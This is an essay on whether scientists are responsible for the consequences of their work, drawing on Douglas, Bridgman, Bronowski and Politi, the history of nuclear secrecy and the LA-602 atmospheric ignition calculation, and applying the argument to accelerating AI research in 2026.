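# Scientists' responsibility for the consequences of their work, and its history in AI research

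## The question and its terms

Whether scientists are responsible for the consequences of their work is a question in the ethics of science. Some people hold that scientists must consider how a discovery is likely to affect the world. Others hold that a scientist's job ends with finding things out, and that politicians, employers and the public can decide what to do with the results. Physicists argued about this after the atomic bomb. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) are arguing about it now, and the consequences they have in mind are very large and very hard to foresee.

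The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model works through an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict it. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, as Jared Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Suppose a researcher finds a change to pretraining that produces the same model with half the computing, but so far it has worked only on small models. A university group could use it to train a model for medical research that it could not otherwise afford. A large AI company would more likely keep its budget the same and get a stronger model sooner, and so would a company that takes less care over safety. The researcher has to decide whether to spend the next year getting the method to work at full size, whether to publish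 it, and whether to warn anyone.

AI companies face versions of this choice. In November 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published measurements of how fast its pretraining had been improving. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who conceded that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged the need for shared safety measures more pressing. Earlier that month its rival Anthropic had chosen to withhold information. Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, study how fast its research was moving, then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate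 other AI developers". Both companies also had commercial reasons for their choices, because a reputation for openness and a trade secret are both valuable. It is therefore hard to tell how far concern for the consequences decided either case.

The question is whether researchers must ask, before continuing, if their work will do good or harm. This is narrower than whether they should stop, because a researcher could ask, decide that the benefits are larger, and publish. Work can also turn out well by luck when the researcher never asked.

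### Responsibility, negligence and recklessness

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) sorts duties by their source. Everyone has general responsibilities as a moral agent, such as the duty not to expose others to unreasonable risk. Role responsibilities come with a position. Those of scientists are to report their data honestly, share important results, answer valid criticism, review one another's papers and train their successors.

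A role usually adds duties without removing any. A new parent, for example, takes on obligations to a child and keeps all the old ones. Occasionally a role does remove a duty. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, though Douglas thinks the rest of us would have to. This is tolerable because the courts give the job of uncovering crime to someone else. Much of the dispute about scientists is over whether their role also removes duties, and Douglas argues that it doesn't. The researcher with the cheaper method has a duty as a scientist to share it, but also a general duty to find out first who might get hurt.

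Douglas takes the definitions of negligence and recklessness from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Negligence is creating an unreasonable risk without noticing it, when one should have noticed, and recklessness is creating such a risk knowingly. Douglas illustrates the difference with a farmer who sets fire to a field one dry summer to clear the brush, and whose fire spreads beyond the farm. The neighbours' losses are the same in both cases, but the farmer was negligent if they never thought about how to control the fire, and reckless if they knew it might spread and lit it anyway because they didn't care.

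Both definitions require the risk to be unreasonable. Driving fast through a city for fun is reckless, but driving just as fast to get a badly injured person to hospital may be justified, even though the driver knows the danger equally well. So a researcher who foresees some harm from cheaper training and publishes anyway has not necessarily been reckless. That depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and on what people get in return. Besides thoughtless people, Feinberg counts as negligent those who considered the risk too hastily and those who deliberately avoided seeing how big it was.

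The usual test of how much someone should have noticed is what a reasonable person would have noticed in similar circumstances. Douglas thinks this test may be easier to apply to scientists than to the average citizen, because scientists work in close communities that constantly discuss the implications of their research, often in print. One can look up what a scientist's colleagues were worried about before an experiment, and AI researchers have left a large record of such worries.

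Cheaper training is also a case of dual use. Knowledge and tools are dual-use if they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, whatever their maker intended. A researcher's good intentions do not limit who uses the result.

### Speculative transitions

Everybody knows what fire does to dry grass, so a farmer can foresee the consequences of lighting one more easily than an AI researcher can foresee the consequences of their work. A speculative transition is a large change in society that a technology might bring, though nobody can be sure whether, when, or in what form it will happen.

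The most important example here is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems. It is also called recursive self-improvement when each generation builds the next. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from METR, cites economic models in which such automation compresses many years of progress into months. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warns against conflating the two. AI could take over all of AI research without causing runaway progress, which depends on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power. Davidson took the evidence of late 2026 as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect runaway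 progress.

By then automated AI research had moved a good way from speculation into practice. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May of that year; before February 2025 the share had been in the low single digits. Anthropic also gives each new model the same exercise, which is to take some code that trains a small AI model and make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude averaged a threefold speedup. In April 2026 it managed about 52-fold, where a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (The exercise is a miniature of the imagined discovery: cheaper training, found by a machine.)

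In another trial, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Choosing what to work on is the part of the research that Anthropic's staff still mostly do themselves.

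Those are a company's figures about its own product. METR, an outside group, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and would not have been surprised by anything between 1.3 and 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speedup. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers at the company described "signs of life".

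Not everyone credits AI with the speedup. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024, still being updated in November 2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when large-scale reinforcement learning arrived and coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic may have got the same boost a year later. A similar doubt applies to OpenAI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's published data that its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Another pseudonymous writer, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replied that the jump coincides with a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described as two years of research coming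 to fruition at once, in which case ordinary human work would explain most of it.

These objections have some force. METR itself thought that causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and outsiders can't check the 80% figure because of the redactions. But the objections concern how much AI has sped up the research. Even if they are correct, AI systems now write most of the code at a leading company and run experiments there.

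Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is that capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and that AI is the plausible cause. In a November 2026 filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected that at some point in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human team and no AI, provided there was no major deliberate slowdown.

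So at the end of 2026 full automation was still a forecast, and superintelligence a more distant one, but partial automation was already in use. That bears on negligence, because in 2010 someone who discovered a cheaper way to train models could fairly have called self-improving machines a remote idea, even though a few researchers had already written about them. In 2026 one of the largest companies in the field was writing about them in a filing.

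### The people who face the question

Academics and the staff of frontier labs do most of this research. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Academics publish at conferences such as NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), where a paper counts for about as much as a journal article does in other sciences. Lab staff publish there too, and people move between the two groups.

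The role responsibilities differ, though. An academic who finds the cheaper method will publish it unless something stops them, since sharing results is part of the job. A lab employee will give it to their employer, who may well keep it secret. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, remarks that labs rarely share even data like those OpenAI released. So an employee who decides not to publish the method has not kept it from the organisation most able to use it. Unease is common inside the labs, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition when Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

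Researchers in both places divide their work into two kinds. Capabilities research, which includes the cheaper training method, makes AI systems able to do more. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The two kinds overlap. The same reinforcement learning methods that make a model honest and harmless also teach it to write code, and a model that reliably does what its developers intend is also more useful to developers with bad intentions.

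### What worried scientists have done

Kaj Sotala's *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* (2013) collects cases, from the alchemists onwards, of scientists who asked the question and disliked the answer. Their responses fall roughly into six types. All six have precedents from before 1939, though the early examples of refusing a client and of resigning are not in Sotala's collection.

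1. Withhold the result. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, kept what he had learned about poisons and explosives "even from my nearest Friends", and John Napier, the inventor of logarithms, hid the details of a new form of artillery after seeing what it could destroy.
2. Change field. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson learned that the military wanted his work on turbulence for modelling poison gas, so he destroyed his unpublished research and took up the study of what causes wars.
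3. Refuse clients. A much-repeated story, which may have improved in the telling, has Michael Faraday declining to help the British government make poison gas for the Crimean War.
4. Build safeguards. In 1936 the physicist Leo Szilard, afraid that Nazi scientists would read his patents on the nuclear chain reaction, asked the British Patent Office to withdraw them and reassign them secretly to the Royal Navy.
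5. Campaign. The chemist Clara Immerwahr tried many times to talk her husband, Fritz Haber, out of developing chemical weapons for Germany in the First World War. It was a campaign with an audience of one, and it failed.
6. Resign. Richardson again: he left Britain's Meteorological Office in 1920, when the government put it under the Air Ministry.

People combined these, not always consistently. Leonardo da Vinci held a post as a military engineer but refused to publish his plans for submarines because of "the evil nature of men" who would use them to sink ships.

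Sotala picked these people because they worried, so the collection doesn't show how common worry was, and Sotala leaves readers to judge which responses succeeded. Secrecy is the most common response in the older cases. The alchemists thought it profoundly wrong to disclose what they knew, and the habit of secrecy continued after them. Secrecy suits a discoverer who is well ahead of everyone else, as Boyle may have been with some of his poisons. But someone who finds a cheaper way to train AI models has to assume that people at every frontier lab, and their AI systems, are looking for the same thing.

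## The argument for responsibility and the case against it

The scientists in Sotala's collection worried about their work of their own accord. According to Douglas, the standard view for about half a century after the Second World War was that scientists didn't need to do so. Douglas traces this view to a movement for freedom in science in the early 1940s. On this view, scientists enjoyed what Hermann Lübbe called "a morally unencumbered freedom from permanent pressure to moral self-reflection". Politicians, ethicists or the public could consider the moral questions instead, as long as they didn't interfere.

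Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, put this boldly in a 1947 essay, "Scientists and Social Responsibility". He argued that understanding nature takes all the ability people have, and that "artificial limitations of tools or subject matter are unthinkable". Bridgman had won the 1946 Nobel Prize for his work at very high pressures, and he had taught J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists building the atomic bomb.

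Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, gives two readings of this, both from a later book by Douglas. On the strong reading, knowledge is worth more than anything that might be lost for its sake. On the weak reading, other things may matter just as much, but making scientists answer for the uses of their work would make that work so much worse that everyone would be worse off.

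The moral responsibility Bridgman rejected was a duty to make sure that society puts discoveries to good use. Such a duty would give society a right to demand that scientists perform it and to punish those who didn't, and Bridgman thought a free society had no such claim on anyone's work. He thought politicians should control things like atomic energy, since they could already choose which research to fund and which industries to regulate. A researcher could agree with all of this and still ask beforehand how a discovery might be used, because asking is a much smaller task than making sure it is used well.

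Bridgman did sometimes consider the consequences of scientific work. During the war he measured how uranium behaves under enormous pressure, and this kind of work helped in designing the type of bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. He said he felt no guilt about the bomb, telling *Time* in 1948, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God." But in March 1946, before the American nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the chance that a bomb might explode the ocean. He worried that if the ocean survived and the public later learned that the argument for its safety had been weak, people might turn on science and end its freedom. This worried him more than the explosion itself, which "would not very much affect a world of dead men". Jalloh finds no contradiction here, because Bridgman let scientists take on responsibility voluntarily, as citizens or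 out of self-interest, and objected only when society imposed it.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, defended free inquiry on other grounds. His essay "The foundations of freedom in science" appeared beside one of Bridgman's in *Physical science and human values* (1947). Polanyi opposed central planning because he thought no planner knows enough to choose problems for all scientists. He held that they make more progress when each chooses their own problems while watching what the others find. Political direction went badly in the Soviet Union. The International Science Council's *A contemporary perspective on the free and responsible practice of science* (2021) reports that a politically favoured theory which rejected genetics dominated there from 1935 to the mid-1960s, while the state dismissed, imprisoned or executed thousands of scientists. Still, Polanyi's argument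 is about who should choose the problems, and it gives scientists no reason to ignore the possible consequences of their choices.

### Bronowski's division of labour

Jacob Bronowski, a British mathematician, also thought scientists should not control the uses of their work, but his reason was democracy. In *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*, Bronowski (1956) told an audience of peace organisations that the public was blaming the wrong people. He said British voters had elected 630 members of Parliament, not the staff of the atomic research centre at Harwell, to make policy in peace and war, and had no business telling scientists they should have kept an invention to themselves. He admired Einstein for writing to President Roosevelt in 1939 about the possibility of an atomic bomb and leaving the decision to him. He contrasted Einstein with Klaus Fuchs, who passed bomb secrets to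 the Soviet Union and so decided alone what to do with an invention.

Scientists keep two duties under this scheme. They must refuse work that they personally find wrong, as a conscientious objector refuses to be a soldier, and governments must let them refuse without ruining their careers. Bronowski had no hope of a general strike by scientists, because too many of them are fallible. They must also teach the public what is coming and how big it is. Winston Churchill began his directive setting up the British atomic project by remarking that he was "personally satisfied with the power of existing explosives". Bronowski thought Churchill could only have written that because he didn't understand how big a million is.

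Both duties assume that the scientist has already thought about consequences. Nobody can refuse a project on grounds of conscience without considering its purpose, and Einstein could warn Roosevelt only because he knew what a chain reaction might do. So Bronowski has a good answer to who should decide, at least about weapons that an elected government orders and pays for, but scientists still have to notice most of the consequences. His answer works less well when no government has ordered the work. A university researcher who posts online a cheaper way to train AI models has also decided what to do with an invention, and has done so for every country without voters having a say.

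### Douglas's argument

Somebody, then, has to notice when research could hurt people. Douglas argued in 2003 that scientists can't hand this job over and keep their independence. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone has a general responsibility to avoid negligence and recklessness.
2. A role cancels a general responsibility only where an institution takes that responsibility over, as the courts do for defence lawyers.
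3. No institution has taken over from scientists the job of thinking about what their research might do.
4. An institution that did so would need authority over every decision in every project, which would destroy scientists' autonomy (their freedom to direct their own work).
5. So scientists must carry the responsibility themselves or lose their autonomy.

The fourth premise is plausible even though scientists have coped with ethics boards reviewing experiments on human subjects. Such a board looks at a project at one stage, and scientists go on making choices afterwards. They adjust a method that isn't working, decide how to classify an odd result, or settle on one interpretation of ambiguous data. Any of these choices can matter to people outside the laboratory, and the published paper may not show that there was a choice. An overseer who took full responsibility would have to follow the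 work throughout and be able to overrule the scientists at any point.

Douglas argues that scientists should not stop thinking about consequences once they have designed a study, as a compromise might allow, because studies rarely go as planned. It would be strange to think hard about expected events and not at all about surprises.

Bridgman would have challenged the second premise by arguing that knowledge may be valuable enough to free scientists from the duty even when nobody else takes it on. Douglas gives two reasons why the pursuit of truth doesn't override other values in this way. The first is that people already refuse to sacrifice some things for it. Controlled experiments on humans would be the best way, and maybe the only way, to learn everything a chemical does to the human body, yet nobody submits their children to biochemical testing. Knowledge is therefore one good among several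 and has to be weighed against the others.

Douglas's other reason is that outsiders can't deal with the consequences on their own. A government may be able to regulate a technology, but it has far less control over the effects of a finding once people know it. A test that reveals an inherited disease, for example, can give a family new choices and obligations even if no treatment exists. Researchers can influence such effects beforehand by choosing what to study and how to present it.

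The point about human experiments defeats the strong reading of Bridgman but hardly affects the weak one, on which scientists should be free because responsibility would hinder their research too much. Against the weak reading, Douglas says only that reflection may slow science down, as care slows a driver, and that everyone should accept the delay. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how long the reflection takes and how often it prevents harm, and Douglas gives examples but no figures. Her examples do support accepting the delay. Before the first bomb test in 1945, Bethe calculated that the explosion could not ignite the atmosphere, and the calculation took little work compared with building the bomb.

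Jalloh defends Bridgman differently, with an analogy to chess. A player who makes a weaker move to teach the opponent may be a good teacher, but to that extent has stopped playing chess. Likewise, Jalloh argues, a scientist acting as a scientist should consider only what serves understanding. This is a good rule for judging theories, since nobody should reject a theory because its truth would be inconvenient. It is much less convincing as a rule for choosing which project to start. A chess player who smells smoke should leave the board even though the rules of chess don't mention fires, and a scientist can likewise have reasons from outside science not to start a project.

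Jalloh accepts that such responsibilities exist but places them outside science proper. Jalloh remarks that the only person close enough to save a drowning child must do it, but because of a general duty everyone has, not because being closest is a special role. This is very close to what Douglas argued in 2003. A scientist who is the only one able to see a danger is in the same position as the person near the child, and it makes little practical difference whether they act as a scientist or as a person.

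### Four objections

People who accept that scientists have ordinary moral duties may still doubt that those duties extend to the uses of research. One common doubt is that nobody can foresee those uses. Science for Peace lists this among the standard objections to talk of scientists' responsibility, and Oppenheimer (1948) raised it in *Physics in the Contemporary World*, the lecture in which he said that "the physicists have known sin". He said that no scientist can hope to evaluate what their research will do for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge. He would not argue against taking responsibility, but he thought that it had achieved very little in the past and would achieve very little in the future, and that it mostly came down to telling learned people to be "properly uncomfortable".

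The definition of negligence answers much of this objection, because it requires scientists to notice only what a reasonable person in their position would have noticed, not to predict the future correctly. Scientists also already predict some effects of their research, since, as Douglas points out, arguing for its relevance is part of their job. A researcher who can tell a funder which diseases a discovery might cure can also consider what else it might do. The objection does hold for some work. A mathematician studying an obscure family of equations may honestly see no uses for it, and has nothing to be negligent about until somebody finds one.

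Oppenheimer also feared that responsibility gave scientists an excuse to intrude on subjects of which they had "neither experience nor knowledge". He said that studying physics doesn't make people philosopher-kings. One could add that scientists have a conflict of interest, because their careers depend on the work going ahead.

But everyone has a duty to avoid unreasonable risks, whether or not they are experts in ethics. Douglas compares scientists to drivers, who must take care without any training in moral philosophy. The main difference is that scientists can do more harm and seldom work in familiar conditions. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, C. P. Snow, a novelist and former scientist, likewise dismissed as nonsense the idea that scientists are radically different from other people. Poor judgement doesn't excuse anyone either. Under Feinberg's definition, even someone who weighs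 a risk conscientiously can be negligent if their judgement is bad enough. So scientists who distrust their own moral judgement still have to consider the risks, and have a reason to consult other people.

The competence objection has some force, though, if the decision is how much danger strangers should bear for somebody else's benefit.

A computer scientist is no better qualified than a bus driver to settle that, and Bronowski's elected government has the better claim to do so. Douglas also allows for some of this, and suggests that the public can share the burden through discussion when a research programme is planned well in advance.

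Another objection is that knowledge is neutral. The facts about uranium are the same whether people use them for power stations or for bombs, so any blame belongs to the users. Bridgman's joke about God makes the same point. Facts are neutral, but people are responsible for what they do, and finding a fact takes a long series of decisions about what to study, whom to work for and whom to tell. The compressibility of a metal is morally neutral, for example, but Bridgman measured it for a weapons project whose general purpose he knew. One may think he was right to help, as many people did during that war, but the neutrality of his measurements doesn't settle the matter, and if anything, dual use makes the question of responsibility harder to avoid.

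In *The collective responsibilities of science*, Politi argues that Douglas is wrong to place the duty on individual scientists. Research groups produce most scientific knowledge, and one person can't be good at doing experiments, writing papers, anticipating social effects and talking to the public all at once. Scientists who are each conscientious can also do harm together by following their community's bad standards. Politi therefore assigns the responsibility to the group first, and has the group divide it among its members.

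Politi takes the model, a beach with a lifeguard, from the philosopher Kristina Rolin. Everyone on the beach has a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but if they all dive in, more people may drown, so the lifeguard goes. Politi adds the philosopher Stephanie Collins's idea that the people who stay on the sand still have membership duties, which include checking that the lifeguard is going and doing something if not. In a laboratory, one or two members might take on thinking about a project's effects, while the rest make sure that they do it and take their findings seriously.

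Politi worries about what happens without that second part. Laboratories that have to satisfy a funder's rules on social responsibility often hire an ethicist, and the other researchers leave the ethics to that person. Junior researchers may also lack the power to object, so Politi recommends written laboratory policies that protect them.

Politi's proposal improves on Douglas's argument in one respect. Her fourth premise concerns outside overseers, who would take away the scientists' freedom. A colleague inside the team can follow the daily decisions without the team as a whole losing control of its work. But the proposal doesn't remove the individual's duty, because each person has to check on the lifeguard. Politi is also mainly concerned with a different duty, steering research towards what society needs, and leaves much of the prevention of harm to existing codes and committees. The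 proposal also works best for a single team. In a field of many thousands of people, each person can reasonably feel that their effort makes no difference, and no one has the authority to assign the jobs.

### How freedom came to carry responsibility

Official bodies have moved far from Bridgman's position. *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (Douglas, 2021) describes how the predominant view in the later twentieth century set social responsibility against the freedom to pursue research. In recent statements, official bodies have "yoked" the two together, and they expect scientists to benefit humanity as well as to treat experimental subjects ethically and communicate their results.

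The International Council for Science, a worldwide federation of scientific organisations, had long defended scientists' freedom to travel, associate and communicate. *Responsibilities of scientists underlined by scientific community* (2011) reports that in September 2011 the council's General Assembly recognised that social responsibilities must accompany this freedom. Bengt Gustafsson, who chaired the council's committee on the subject, told Irwin that this was partly because problems such as climate change and food insecurity need science to solve them. Some of the pressure therefore came from wanting more help from scientists, not only from fear of what they might invent. In October 2017 the American Association for the Advancement of Science adopted a statement that Aiello (2017) describes as affirming the "critical link" between freedom and responsibility.

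The International Science Council, which succeeded the older federation, went further in its 2021 paper. It holds that scientists must think about how others might use their work and advise people about the risks and benefits. The Council bases this duty on science's unusual power to change the world. Douglas had argued in 2003 that power makes the duty more urgent but doesn't create it, because everyone has the duty. A junior researcher on a minor project might conclude from the Council's reasoning that the duty is for more powerful people.

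A declaration can't prove that scientists have a duty, but it can affect who counts as negligent, because negligence depends partly on what a community expects of its members. After 2011 it became harder for scientists to claim that nobody expected them to think about consequences. Practice has changed less. Politi cites evidence that many researchers still see producing knowledge as their main or only duty and regard reflection on its social effects as unusual. Douglas adds that much of the system for overseeing research dates from the older view. The Australian Academy of Science's *Freedom and responsibility of science* warns, by contrast, that too much regulation would deprive society of benefits by preventing research.

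### The cheaper training method

Suppose the researcher in the earlier example, who can train the same AI model with half the computing, leads a small university team. The method skips text from which the model seems to have little left to learn.

The first premise applies to the team as it does to anyone. Under the second and third, the team should look for an institution that has already taken over the job. The university's ethics board protects human subjects, and this project doesn't involve any. A government might test finished models, but by then the method could be in use worldwide. A funder can ask about risks at the start, before anyone knows that the method works. Each of these institutions may catch some risks, but none relieves the team of the whole duty.

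A technical detail illustrates the fourth premise. To claim that the cheaper model is "the same", the team has to choose tests and compare scores. If the method skips rare but important text, such as examples of how to respond to someone in danger, the average score might not change. An outside reviewer would see matching scores in the paper. Only someone who knew what the method had skipped would think to test for the difference, and that person is almost certainly on the team.

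So the team has two kinds of question to ask. Some are about what happens if the work succeeds: who could afford to train a powerful model at the new price, whether careless developers would gain as much as careful ones, and whether cheaper experiments would help AI systems improve their successors. Others are about errors, such as what would happen if a hospital relied on a model with a gap that the tests had missed. Following Politi, the team could give one member the time to work on these questions and the authority to delay publication, while the others, including students, check that the questions are being worked on.

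Having asked, the team may find that the benefits to medical researchers outweigh the dangers, and publish with a clear conscience. In weighing the two, they would have to consider whether another laboratory was about to find the same method. They don't have to prove that the method is harmless or predict the future of AI, and a careful judgement that turns out to be wrong doesn't by itself make them negligent.

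The duty does not by itself ban any research, either. Douglas thinks some knowledge could in theory be too dangerous to pursue, but finds the case for prohibition very hard to make. Nobody can be sure what a research programme will discover, knowledge has value, and there are usually other ways to limit the harm. The exceptions would be extreme, such as knowledge that people could use only to do terrible things, or research that threatened free inquiry. Douglas expects the vast majority of research to continue, with some changes in how scientists do it. For this team, the changes might be another month of tests, a warning in the paper about what the method leaves out, and a conversation with people who work on AI safety before the code goes online.

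## Physicists and biologists, 1939 to 1975

Scientists who consider the possible consequences of their work also need a way to act on their conclusions. Nuclear physicists tried several ways between 1939 and the 1950s, and geneticists tried another in the 1970s.

### Szilard and the chain reaction

Leo Szilard had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. They require a nucleus that releases more than one neutron when a neutron hits it, so that each reaction sets off others, and nobody yet knew of one. In 1935, Szilard nevertheless proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also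 suspected that he had taken out patents to make money. Szilard predicted that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late to act.

In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Szilard wanted to find out whether the split released spare neutrons, and to keep the answer from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" As Szilard later told the story, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent isn't remote if you may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

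Szilard's allies were mostly refugees too. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, explains that American-born physicists were so unused to military applications of their science that they hardly realised what needed doing.

By mid-March, Fermi's and Szilard's experiments had both found the neutrons. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority, and the *Physical Review* held their papers back. Szilard's group then worked out a scheme in which physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. By early April the group had won over a rival team in Washington, the editor of the *Physical Review*, two prominent British physicists and,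 despite his doubts, Niels Bohr.

They still needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published that fission releases neutrons, though not how many. Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep to such a pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were pushing it. Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy, and Szilard had promised a cable that didn't come for weeks. The French also wanted credit for their discoveries, which would help them raise money for nuclear power, and a mistaken press release had led them to think the Americans had already let the secret out.

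On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office in Berlin. Official research programmes followed in both countries. Weart found that the French group and Fermi's were the only two then doing this kind of experiment, so they had more power to delay the result than they realised. Each had assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem.

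Szilard had more success in keeping research unpublished in 1940. He held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but George Pegram, the head of the department, eventually took Szilard's side. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Louis Turner at Princeton also agreed to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element now called plutonium, though he didn't realise it did.

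In June two physicists at Berkeley, who hadn't seen the connection with bombs, published the first step of Turner's process. Other scientists, some as far away as Britain, protested. Meanwhile, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired, and they agreed. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, with no help from the government.

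Weart thinks that publishing the carbon measurement "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. It is hard to be more certain, because the German programme had other problems. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* attributes the programme's weakness to the scientists' doubts that they could deliver a bomb in time.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed, partly because France was falling to the German army. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit. AI researchers care about credit just as much, and a similar arrangement might work for them. But nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office, while AI researchers can post their papers online themselves.

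### Could a bomb ignite the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, thought this very unlikely and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. But J. Robert Oppenheimer took the possibility seriously enough to travel to Michigan by train and discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942, while Nautilus dates it to July 1943.

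Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report, LA-602, in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first bomb test. They asked whether very hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy by radiation.

To estimate the gain, they used the reaction they feared most, in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. It releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and they assumed every fusion would release that much. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed any two that touched would fuse.

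Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The physicists divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain at each temperature and called the result the safety factor. A fire could spread only if the factor fell below one.

The air never gained energy faster than it lost it. At lower temperatures it would lose energy thousands of times faster than it gained it. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at 10 MeV, or roughly a hundred billion degrees, the air would lose energy only about 1.6 times as fast as it gained it. But a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. To ignite the air, it would also have to heat a large volume, because otherwise the helium nuclei would carry their energy out of the hot region. The Trinity bomb had split little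 more than a kilogram of material. The physicists calculated that heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius would take the energy from about 1,500 tonnes, even with perfect efficiency and all the energy going into the air.

They still called further work "highly desirable", since the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. Alexander Zucker, a young scientist who used it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the measurements mattered. Nitrogen fused less readily than the report had assumed, so its pessimistic assumption had erred on the side of caution.

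A more dramatic version of the story comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. According to Buck, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the scientists' estimate met that condition. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and said of ignition that it "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In March 1946, Bethe (1946) had been more patient in public, calling the concern "very well taken" and agreeing that it needed detailed examination. No surviving calculation seems to produce the three in a million figure, and LA-602 doesn't contain a probability.

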